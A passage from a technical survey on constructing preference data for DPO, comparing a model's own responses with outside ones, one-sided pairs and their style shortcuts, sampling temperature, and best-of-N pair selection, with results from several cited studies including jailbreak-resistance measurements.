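Training on a pair of responses helps only if what the policy learns carries over to other responses, because it will almost never write the same long response again. A policy that gives each word a probability of one half would repeat a particular 200-word response about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. A common argument against outside data is that a policy can learn little from a response it would never write, but the same reasoning would rule out training on the policy's own responses.

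In the length example, DPO with $\beta = 1$ trains on comparisons of lengths 2 and 4, which the starting policy hardly ever writes, until the implied preferences match the labels. If the model can adjust each length separately, length 2 grows from 0.8% to 5.6% of its responses and average quality rises from 1.52 to 1.64. Comparisons of lengths 0 and 1, which the policy does write, would raise quality to 2.86. If the model can learn only a general preference for longer or shorter responses, it learns from the comparisons of lengths 2 and 4 that shorter is better, which is wrong for the lengths it normally writes. It then writes a single line 88% of the time, and quality falls to 0.36.

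Pan and colleagues prove a theorem that matches the first case. If a good response is missing from the dataset, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged. The proof assumes the model can adjust each response's probability separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all responses, so the result covers the direct effect of training but not generalisation. The theorem also implies a drawback of building the dataset from the policy's own responses. If the policy never writes an excellent answer, DPO has no direct way to make one more likely.

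Their experiments show how much an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from text that others wrote. They also analyzed DPO with preferred responses fixed in advance and rejected responses sampled from the policy as it trained. For a small $\beta$, the factor $1-p$ in DPO's gradient stays near one half. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ over rejected responses $y_l$ sampled from the policy is zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. The term for the rejected response therefore drops out at first order, leaving $\beta/2$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. The next term in the expansion acts as a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

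To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues trained Tulu 3 SFT, an 8B model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, using the best available response to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 chat prompts with reference answers. The length-corrected win rate rose from 12.7% to 35.8% with plain imitation and to 37.6% with DPO. With 4,603 prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, it reached 18.7% with imitation and 19.0% with DPO. The prediction held, and most of the learning came from responses that other models had written.

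Imitation works this well only if the outside text is good. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM, a 9B model, to imitate the highest-scoring of 64 responses in seven languages together. When the responses were EuroLLM's own, its average score on a set of language tests barely changed. When they came from aya, a 3B model, the average fell by 6.8 points. DPO on responses from the same 3B model raised the average by 0.2 points. The DPO loss depends only on how training changes the ratio of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities, which limits how far the policy can move towards a weak model's text.

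### Pairs that mix own and outside responses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, compared several ways of combining own and outside responses. They started from the same 8B Tulu model and collected eight responses to each prompt. Four were the model's own, and four came from a pool of open models that included the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen2 families. (This pool also has 17 members, but it isn't UltraFeedback's.) A language model with about 70 billion parameters scored each response from 0 to 9, and the team built pairs from the scores in four ways:

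- own responses only, with six possible pairs per prompt;
- outside responses only, also with six;
- one own response and four outside ones, in any of their ten combinations;
- one own response, paired with each of the four outside ones.

Each method then supplied four pairs per prompt with the same distribution of margins, so the size of the score gap can't explain differences between methods. He and colleagues trained with DPO and averaged benchmark results for chat, reasoning, coding and mathematics on a 100-point scale. Pairing a response from the model being trained with an outside response did best, beating outside-only pairs by 1.38 points and own-only pairs by 2.56. The model averaged 34.0 before DPO and 40.4 after DPO on ordinary, unselected pairs.

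Own-only pairs finished last, 1.18 points behind outside-only pairs, although many teams treat on-policy data as the safe choice. He and colleagues suggest that each mixed pair contrasts the current policy with something new while keeping the data relevant to it. Differences in response quality may also have contributed. The researchers matched score margins across methods but not the scores themselves, and their experiments show that pairs of high-scoring responses train a better model. If the pool wrote better responses than the 8B model, own-only pairs had weaker preferred responses.

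The mixing rule added 0.65 points when the team used it on top of their rules for scoring and selecting responses, much less than when they tested it alone. The benefit also depended on letting the preferred response come from either writer, since versions of the mix in which one writer always supplied it did far worse.

Pan and colleagues started from the same model but used a smaller share of its own responses. For a random 10% or 20% of UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled eight responses from the model, kept the one that a 27B reward model scored highest, and paired it with the dataset's preferred response. Whichever of the two scored higher became the preferred response. When the rest of the data had strong preferred responses, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% with none of the model's own responses to 39.4% with 10% and 39.2% with 20%. With weaker preferred responses, it rose only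 from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. Each figure is the average of three runs.

A small share of the model's own responses was therefore enough, and doubling it added nothing. The gain was uneven across tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by about a point, scores for general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed, and the score on a truthfulness test fell from 58.6 to 56.7 with the stronger dataset. The sampling rule may explain part of the gain, because the best of eight attempts is a stronger response to compare against than the low-quality response it often replaced.

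The quality of the preferred response mattered more than the quality of the rejected one. When the rejected response was always the worst one, better preferred responses raised the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. A stronger outside model therefore helps most when it writes the preferred responses.

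### Own responses against outside responses

Zhang and colleagues tested the on-policy argument outside English. They translated prompts into six European languages and kept the English originals. An 8B reward model trained on English preferences scored 64 responses to each prompt, and they paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. In the main runs, each model trained on its own responses. They then repeated the procedure but trained the 9B EuroLLM on responses from the 3B aya model.

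They conclude that a model's own responses are clearly better and that the origin of the data, rather than its quality, explains the gap, but their results are less decisive. When trained on all seven languages together, the 9B model gained an average of about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with the 3B model's. Its own responses did better in five languages, while the 3B model's did better in Danish and Italian.

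The experiment also can't separate the effect of a response's origin from the effect of its quality, because the outside responses came from a model a third of the size. The 9B model wrote its responses at a temperature of 0.7 and the 3B model at 0.1. The lower temperature makes 64 responses to one prompt much more alike, so the outside pairs probably had smaller quality gaps, which by itself could weaken training.

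Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found much larger differences, in both directions. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using every order of the model's own data and outside data. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the current model generated its own pairs by answering the same prompts twice. PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

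| Data used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned with human preferences, gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback in the first round. Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and it gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses. After it had trained on UltraFeedback, however, its own responses became a much better source. Phi-2 got slightly worse with its own responses and barely improved with UltraFeedback.

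Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes good responses, so its own samples contain little worth reinforcing, and it needs varied examples from elsewhere. A stronger model already writes good responses and does better by refining them. To determine the stage, they have the judge compare the policy's responses with the outside ones, and their rule is to use whichever source currently writes the responses the judge prefers. The policy's own responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. For Zephyr, the share rose to 66% after a round of training on outside data.

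The rule predicted the better source in most cases. One exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The policy won 58% of comparisons at that point, yet outside data improved it by 8.5 points and its own responses by 5.5. Another exception occurred when the team replaced DPO with a related method, SLiC-HF. The rule recommended that Llama-3 train on its own responses after a round of outside data, but the model's win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

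### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement goes away after accounting for the quality of the outside models. He and colleagues' pool included models stronger than the policy, and pairs of outside responses worked better than pairs of the policy's own responses. Zhang and colleagues used an outside model weaker than the policy, and the policy's own pairs did somewhat better. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, whether UltraFeedback helped a model depended roughly on how its responses compared with the model's own. The same dataset can therefore be a good source for one model and a poor one for its successor. UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, and an 8B model released the following year already beat them more often than not.

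Quality can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's preferred responses 59% of the time. Zephyr improved by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 when trained on UltraFeedback and 5.6 when trained on pairs of its own responses.

The pairing rule may explain this result. UltraFeedback picks its preferred response from four, each by a different model, while each Llama or Zephyr pair was two random samples from a single model. Sun and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's advantage to its greater diversity, which they measure as the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses. UltraFeedback pairs probably also had wider margins, and the experiment doesn't show whether diversity or margin mattered. Zhang and colleagues got a strong contrast from a single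 model by choosing the pair from 64 candidates, so the model's own responses in their study could teach it more than two random samples would.

The effect of the response source depends on the task used to measure it. On AlpacaEval, which measures which chat answers a judge prefers, the source moved scores by up to 13 points in a single round. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two sources on tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and grammar, few scores moved by more than two points. Pan and colleagues saw both patterns within the same models in their mixing experiment. The choice of source therefore matters more to a team that wants a more pleasant chatbot than to one that wants better exam scores.

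The choice of judge may matter as much, and two of the studies disagree about which kind works better. He and colleagues found that labels from a 70B language model produced better training data than labels from a specialised 27B reward model, by 1.4 points on average. Pan and colleagues reported better results with that same reward model than with a language model as judge. Both groups started from the same 8B policy. If the choice of judge can reverse a 1.4-point difference, it could also reverse a gap of one or two points between a model's own responses and outside ones. None of the four studies used human annotators to label the pairs or trained a policy larger than 9 billion parameters, so they don't show which source is best for a large model tuned on human labels.

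A team can still run a small test on its own case before building a full dataset. Sun and colleagues compared a model's own responses with outside ones on 2,000 prompts, using about 3% of the resources of one training epoch. They point out that the result depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge favours a model's responses for their formatting or confident tone, those responses will come out ahead for the wrong reason.

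## When preferred and rejected responses come from different models

Some preference datasets assign labels without a judge. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs always labels GPT-4's response as preferred and a response from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model as rejected. The labels require no work beyond generating the responses, and most of them are probably right. But a policy can fit every label by learning to recognise GPT-4's style, without learning what makes an answer good.

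### How style can predict the label

Suppose GPT-4 uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the weaker model uses it in 30%. A rule that always picks the response with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have any, matches 80% of the labels without reading a word of the answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive the general formula. If a share $a$ of the preferred model's responses have some feature, and a share $b$ of the other model's do, a rule that looks only at this feature matches the labels with probability

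$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|a - b|.$$

Collecting more pairs doesn't bring this closer to one half, because $a$ and $b$ are fixed properties of the two models. A rule that combines several such properties can do even better.

The shortcut matters because each DPO update is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the implied probability of the correct label. If style alone raises $p$ from its initial 50% to 98%, the pair keeps only 4% of its original weight, and the policy learns little more from it about why the chlorophyll answer is better than the frost answer. A reward model could learn the same shortcut, as with the code specialist's short introductions, but the experiments below all used DPO.

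### A safety test with seven kinds of pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven ways of building pairs for six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on examples from UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts.

In three of the seven datasets, the model being trained wrote every rejected response, and the preferred response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or an existing dataset in which people had chosen it over another response. In three other datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst of several candidates. The candidates came from the model being trained, from all six small models, or from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. The last dataset used the original pairs with their human labels.

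With UltraFeedback prompts, the choice of method changed each of the six models' average score on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness by no more than two points. Some individual scores changed much more. After training on pairs that preferred GPT-4o's responses to its own, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test, compared with 47% with the original pairs, but it scored 11 points higher on truthfulness. None of these tests measures the quality of chat responses, which the choice of source affected most in the experiments above.

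Wang and colleagues then rebuilt all seven datasets with SafeRLHF prompts and tested the tuned models on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and a 5, the most harmful rating, counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Pairs used for training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
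|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best over worst of the model's own responses | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best over worst from six small models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
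| Larger model's response over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Dataset's preferred response over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |

Pairs made only from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack rate for every model, and the three one-sided datasets gave the highest. Two of those datasets preferred a stronger model's responses. The third preferred responses from Alpaca models, some of them no larger than the models in training, and did just as badly, so the strength of the preferred model can't explain the high attack rates. The pattern was the same with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

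The gap between own-only pairs and one-sided pairs reflects both which models wrote the responses and how the pairs were chosen. A reward model chose the own-only pairs with safety in mind, but nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was safer than the one it replaced. If both responses refused the request, the model could learn only a difference in wording from the pair. Comparing own-only pairs with the 11-model pool is fairer, since a reward model chose both sets, and there the average gap is 8 points instead of 40. That smaller gap also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder one, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the 11-model pool did as well as own-only pairs or better for all six models, though one-sided pairs still did worst for five of them. With 100 requests, a rate near 30% has a standard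 error of about 5 points.

### Signs of the shortcut during training

The training loss suggests that the models learned from one-sided pairs without learning much about safety. The DPO loss always starts at 0.69, before the policy has learned to favor either response. On pairs that preferred GPT-4o's response to the model's own, it fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and stayed there, while on own-only pairs it declined slowly and remained fairly high. The policy could thus distinguish GPT-4o's text from its own almost immediately, yet the resulting model complied with harmful requests far more often.

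Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. On the pairs with GPT-4o, it scored nearly every preferred response close to 1 and nearly every rejected response close to 0, but on pairs made only from the model's own responses, the scores overlapped. They then compared the classifier's loss with the attack rate for all 42 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the safest models came from datasets where the classifier did moderately well. Where it separated the responses too easily, it was probably relying on style, and where it could barely separate them, the pairs may have held little information about safety.

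They tried to find which feature was responsible by removing likely ones from the pairs in which the dataset's response was preferred to the model's own. Matching the average lengths changed the attack rate from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt left it at 53%. None of these features alone explains the problem. A policy that can recognise in several ways which model wrote a response loses little when one of them is removed.

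### Keeping the writers and changing the sides

One test by He and colleagues avoids the problem of the missing judge because it used their scored pairs, each with one response from the 8B Tulu model and one from an outside model. In one dataset, either response could be preferred. In another, the Tulu model's response was always preferred, and in a third, the outside model's response was. The table gives the results on three chat and general benchmarks, along with the Tulu model's scores before DPO.

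| Pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either side | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Own response always preferred | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Own response always rejected | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

All three datasets had the same proportion of own and outside responses, and the judge rated the preferred response higher in every pair, so wrong labels can't explain the gaps. But response quality may have varied between the datasets, since prompts on which an 8B model beats an outside model are probably easier than average.

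He et al. suggest that a model learns superficial patterns when a given writer's responses are always preferred or always rejected. They attribute the collapse in the last row to DPO lowering the probability of the policy's own text in every pair. In Pan et al.'s analysis, training on such pairs works much like plain imitation, which seems to imply a milder result. But the analysis assumes that rejected responses are sampled from the current policy throughout training. With a fixed dataset, DPO keeps lowering the probability of the starting model's text after the policy has moved away from that model, which may explain the difference.

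One-sided pairs can still be useful. When the model's own responses were always preferred, it improved by 6.5 points on average, scoring higher on the two chat benchmarks but lower on LiveBench.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much better results from one-sided pairs. For about 265,000 prompts, they paired a response from Qwen 2.5 3B with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labeled the 3B response as preferred, without a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the same 8B Tulu model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o scored responses from a pool that included 70B models, raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B averages only 57.5, so the trained model scored well above both models that generated the pairs.

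Their explanation is that a pair can teach a direction of improvement even when both responses are poor. They demonstrate it with a Llama model that used about six bold section headings per response. Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced its average to 4.4. But after DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81 per response and turned almost every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it wrote about one heading per response.

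This experiment also illustrates the shortcut. DPO extrapolated from a small, consistent difference far beyond anything in the data, and it would do the same with an unintended difference in style.

Geng and colleagues analyse when the direction is a good one in a much simpler setting, a logistic regression that sorts random points into two classes. Each model is a vector of length one, and $\theta^*$ is the vector that sorts every point correctly. Training a student to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a worse teacher $\theta_r$ moves it, on average, in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. A limited amount of this training improves the student if

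$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_\Delta \rangle,$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the two teachers and the student align with $\theta^*$, and $u_0$ and $u_\Delta$ are the parts of the student and of $\theta_c - \theta_r$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side grows with the gap between the teachers. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. If errors point in random directions, this rarely happens in a model with many parameters. With a student that is 80% accurate, teachers at 70% and 60%, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs help.

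Training gives each language model consistent tendencies, so real models don't differ in random directions. The theorem still applies to two teachers with such tendencies, but we can no longer assume that most pairs will work.

Olmo 3, the best-known open model to use the method, was trained with DPO on a mixture of delta-learning pairs and pairs judged by a GPT model (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Each kind of pair improved performance on different tasks, and combining them improved performance overall. This supports using one-sided pairs for part of a dataset, but not as a replacement for judged pairs. The model could have learned to favor length as a shortcut from both kinds, because the preferred response was much longer in a large share of pairs.

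### A less favourable replication

Curci and colleagues applied the delta-learning recipe to an existing dataset, which the makers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had built using many models and an AI judge. Curci's team kept the prompts, replaced the responses with those of two models from one family, and always preferred the larger model's response. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks after DPO, in points, for four of the models they trained. The last column uses responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores instead of judging each response.

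| Model trained | Original judged data | Two models (average of five pairings) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

During training, the policy ranked the preferred response higher more often on the two-model data than on the judged data, a difference of about 27%, yet it improved less. This is consistent with the policy learning a shortcut, such as telling the responses apart by their formatting. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the markers around the final answer, distinguished preferred from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo 2 pairing and 100% for another pairing. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random preferred response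 above a random rejected one.) In the Qwen and Gemma pairings, the preferred response was also longer more than 80% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairings had no such length bias and still did poorly.

The nine-model data helped three of the four models, but never as much as the judged data did. It may not fully test diversity, because the team sorted the nine models into three tiers and always preferred the response from the higher tier. A policy that could recognise which model wrote each response could still predict every label. The judged data also differed in which models wrote the responses and how the pairs were chosen, so one-sidedness alone can't be assumed to explain the gap.

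### When one-sided pairs are likely to work

Which model writes the rejected response seems to matter most. In *More is Less* and in the worst case He and colleagues tested, the policy itself always wrote the rejected response. In the delta-learning recipe, the policy wrote neither response. Geng and colleagues also paired the 8B Llama 3.1 model's own responses with those of a 3B sibling. Preferring its own responses raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while preferring the sibling's lowered it to 63.2. The effects are small, and when the sibling's responses were preferred, most of the labels were also wrong, but the direction agrees with He and colleagues' test.

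The model that writes the preferred responses also has to be better at the specific task. GPT-4o judged Qwen 3B's response better than Qwen 1.5B's in 80.5% of cases, so assuming the larger model's response is better works well enough for general quality. The assumption was wrong for safety, because the 3B model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than the 1.5B model. Training on their pairs lowered the Tulu model's average jailbreak resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B, where the larger model is more resistant, lowered it only to 89.2%. The choice of models can't fully explain these drops, since the original Tulu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts were partly responsible.

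Preference pairs from stronger models can make a model worse. DPO training on pairs that preferred Qwen 72B's responses to those of the 14B or 32B version left the Tulu model worse than it was before. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the Tulu model's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to avoid good answers.

The disagreement between Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues remains partly unexplained. When Geng and colleagues trained the 7B OLMo 2 model, pairs that marked Qwen 2.5 3B's response as preferred over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's averaged 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 for the judged OLMo 2 data. When Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version, judged data added 4.8 points, while five two-model pairings lost 0.1 on average. The studies differed in model size, prompts, benchmarks and the models that wrote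 the responses. Curci and colleagues also found that learning rates suited to the judged data often badly damaged models trained on two-model data, so results from two-model data may depend heavily on how aggressively the model is trained.

### Letting each source appear on both sides

The simple remedy is to collect responses from every source, have a judge compare them, and let either source win. Suppose the outside model supplies the preferred response in a share $q$ of the pairs, and the judge doesn't itself favour the stylistic feature. Averaging Curci and colleagues' formula over the pairs shows that a rule based on the feature now matches the labels with probability

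$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|2q - 1|\,|a - b|.$$

In the bold-text example this is 80% when the outside model always wins, 65% when it wins three quarters of the time, and 50% when it wins half. A team can bring the win rate to one half by discarding some of the stronger model's wins, but if the outside model wins 80 of every 100 comparisons, only 40 pairs remain. Sampling more responses from the weaker model keeps more of the data, because its best attempts win more often.

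Each model has to supply half of the preferred responses within each kind of prompt, not just overall. If the outside model's responses are always preferred on mathematics and the policy's are always preferred on casual chat, the totals can be equal, but the policy can still learn to predict every label from the kind of prompt and which model wrote the response.

Balancing doesn't always improve results. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, about a fifth of the labels flipped, but the tuned model averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it reached with one-sided labels. Balancing also doesn't remove a judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers, which can apply whichever model wrote them. Before training, a team can fit a classifier to formatting features alone, as Curci and colleagues did, and run it separately on each kind of prompt. If the classifier predicts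 the labels much better than chance, the policy can also use formatting to predict them.

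## Temperature, number of samples and variety within a pair

When one model writes both responses, the policy can't use the writer's identity to predict the label. But two responses from one model may be so similar that the judge has little basis for preferring one. How much they differ depends on the sampling settings, the number of responses a team draws for each prompt and the rule for picking two of them.

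### How temperature changes the draw

Before each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score. If $z_i$ is the score of word $i$, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At the usual default of 1, the formula leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the top-scoring words, and near 0 the model picks the top word every time.

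Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows their probabilities and the chance that two independent draws give the same word, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. The last column shows the chance that two responses match for 20 words in a row, with the same three scores at every step.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Two draws match | Two 20-word responses match |
|---|---|---|---|
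| 0.2 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 99% | 76% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 77% | 1 in 210 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 51% | 1 in 690,000 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 39% | 1 in 190 million |

Exact repeats are therefore rare except at low temperatures, but two responses can make the same mistake without matching word for word. Higher temperatures make shared mistakes less common but reduce quality somewhat, since the lowest-scoring word appears 19% of the time at a temperature of 2, compared with 9% at 1.

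### Cutting off unlikely words

Two other settings limit this damage by removing unlikely words before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable words and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With $k = 2$ and a temperature of 1, two of the three words above remain, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and two draws match 61% of the time. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ it keeps the same two words, because 0.67 and 0.24 sum to 0.91. Unlike top-k, it keeps more words when the probabilities are spread out and fewer when they are concentrated.

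Teams often combine these settings. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) draws eight responses per prompt from a 7B model at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-$p$ of 0.95.

The sampling settings should match those the policy will use during tuning, or the reward model will train on text that differs from what it later scores. Bai and colleagues stopped using top-p when they compared their models, because annotators preferred the RLHF models' responses without it. They presume this was because the models had been trained without it. A cut-off such as top-p also weakens the reweighting method described earlier, because words outside the cut-off could not appear in the old data and reweighting cannot add them.

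### Why near-identical responses waste a label

An annotator has to read both responses whether or not they differ, and if they are almost equally good, the label is close to random.

The training signal also shrinks. In DPO, the gradients for two identical responses cancel exactly, and those for responses that share most of their text mostly cancel. The remaining update applies to the few words that differ, and its direction is nearly random because the label is noisy.

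### Choosing two responses out of N

Sampling costs much less than human labelling, so a team can draw more responses than it needs and choose which two to label. Eight responses make 28 possible pairs, and 16 make 120. The team can pick two at random, pick the two that an existing reward model provisionally scores highest and lowest, or pick the two least alike.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between two random responses is 1.1 standard deviations, however many responses the team draws. The expected gap between the best and worst responses grows with $N$. The gap between the best response and a random one of the others also grows, but more slowly.

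| Responses drawn | Best against worst | Best against a random other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The first few extra responses matter most. Going from 2 to 8 adds 1.7 standard deviations to the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores, about as much as going from 8 to 60, so dataset builders tend to stop early. *Anyprefer* (2025) draws five responses to balance variety against cost, then pairs the one its judge scores highest with the one it scores lowest. *BEACON* (2025) compares drawing a fixed 16 responses with a procedure that starts with three and draws more only while the expected benefit justifies it.

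Anthropic instead used extra samples to raise the quality of the responses annotators saw. In one phase of its 2022 project, a reward model usually scored 16 responses and the interface showed the best. When both responses in a pair are the best of 16, the expected gap between them falls to about 0.6 standard deviations. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with annotators on 70% of held-out comparisons from this phase and 74% of those from ordinary sampling. The extra sampling also slowed the conversations, and Anthropic raised crowdworkers' pay after they complained.

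Choosing pairs with a wide quality gap makes labels more reliable but leaves out some comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) shows that a larger $N$ widens margins but reduces connectivity (how well the comparisons link different responses to one another). With $N = 200$, nearly every pair contains one very good and one very bad response, so the reward model learns little about how two middling responses compare. The paper also shows that best-against-worst pairs generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because both responses come from the same set of candidates.

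### How the provisional scorer's errors enter the data

Provisional scores contain errors, so choosing the highest score favours responses that the scorer overrates. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses then differ by 5 points in score on average, but by only 2.5 in true quality.

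If the scorer's errors are random, they do little harm when the pair is the best and worst of 16 responses. The scorer puts the wrong one first less than 2% of the time, compared with 25% for two random responses.

The result is much worse if the error is a consistent bias, such as a preference for long responses. Suppose length is unrelated to quality in the original samples. The scorer marks the longer response as preferred in 75% of random pairs and in more than 98% of best-against-worst pairs, so a policy can fit nearly every label by learning to write longer responses. Having people relabel the selected pairs barely helps, because the higher-scored response is usually both better and longer. The longer response is truly better in about 97% of the selected pairs, compared with 50% before selection.

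### What happens when N grows

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 5 to 200 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the responses with a reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst for each prompt. AlpacaEval scores fluctuated or fell as the number of responses grew. The decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one Mistral model improved slightly before it declined.

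With 200 responses per prompt, they then tried other ways of choosing the preferred and rejected responses. The best results usually came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average instead of the worst one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-corrected win rate by about 3 points, to 48.2%. Pairing the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but a weaker model, as one would expect if some superficial feature made the two responses easy to tell apart.

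Their practical rule takes the preferred response from all the samples and uses the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a good proxy for a response two standard deviations below average, but if scores are normally distributed, it is typically only about 1.2 below. The rule may therefore work for another reason, such as avoiding badly broken text. Drawing more responses under this rule improved results up to a point. A reward model supplied every label, so the experiment doesn't show how many samples work best with human annotators.

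### Picking the two responses that are least alike

A team can avoid the scorer by comparing the responses themselves. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about. The embedding is the average of a language model's internal values over the response, without the prompt. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. In a check on 20 pairs, these similarities hardly changed during DPO, so a team could choose its pairs once, before training.

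The only test of choosing a pair from several candidates used SHP2, a newer version of the SHP dataset of Reddit answers. Most prompts had three answers, all written by people, and votes replaced annotators' labels. The researchers trained models of 1.3, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters on the least similar pair, the most similar pair, a random pair, or a pair representing two clusters of answers. They then measured the gap between each model's implicit scores for the preferred and rejected answers in held-out comparisons.

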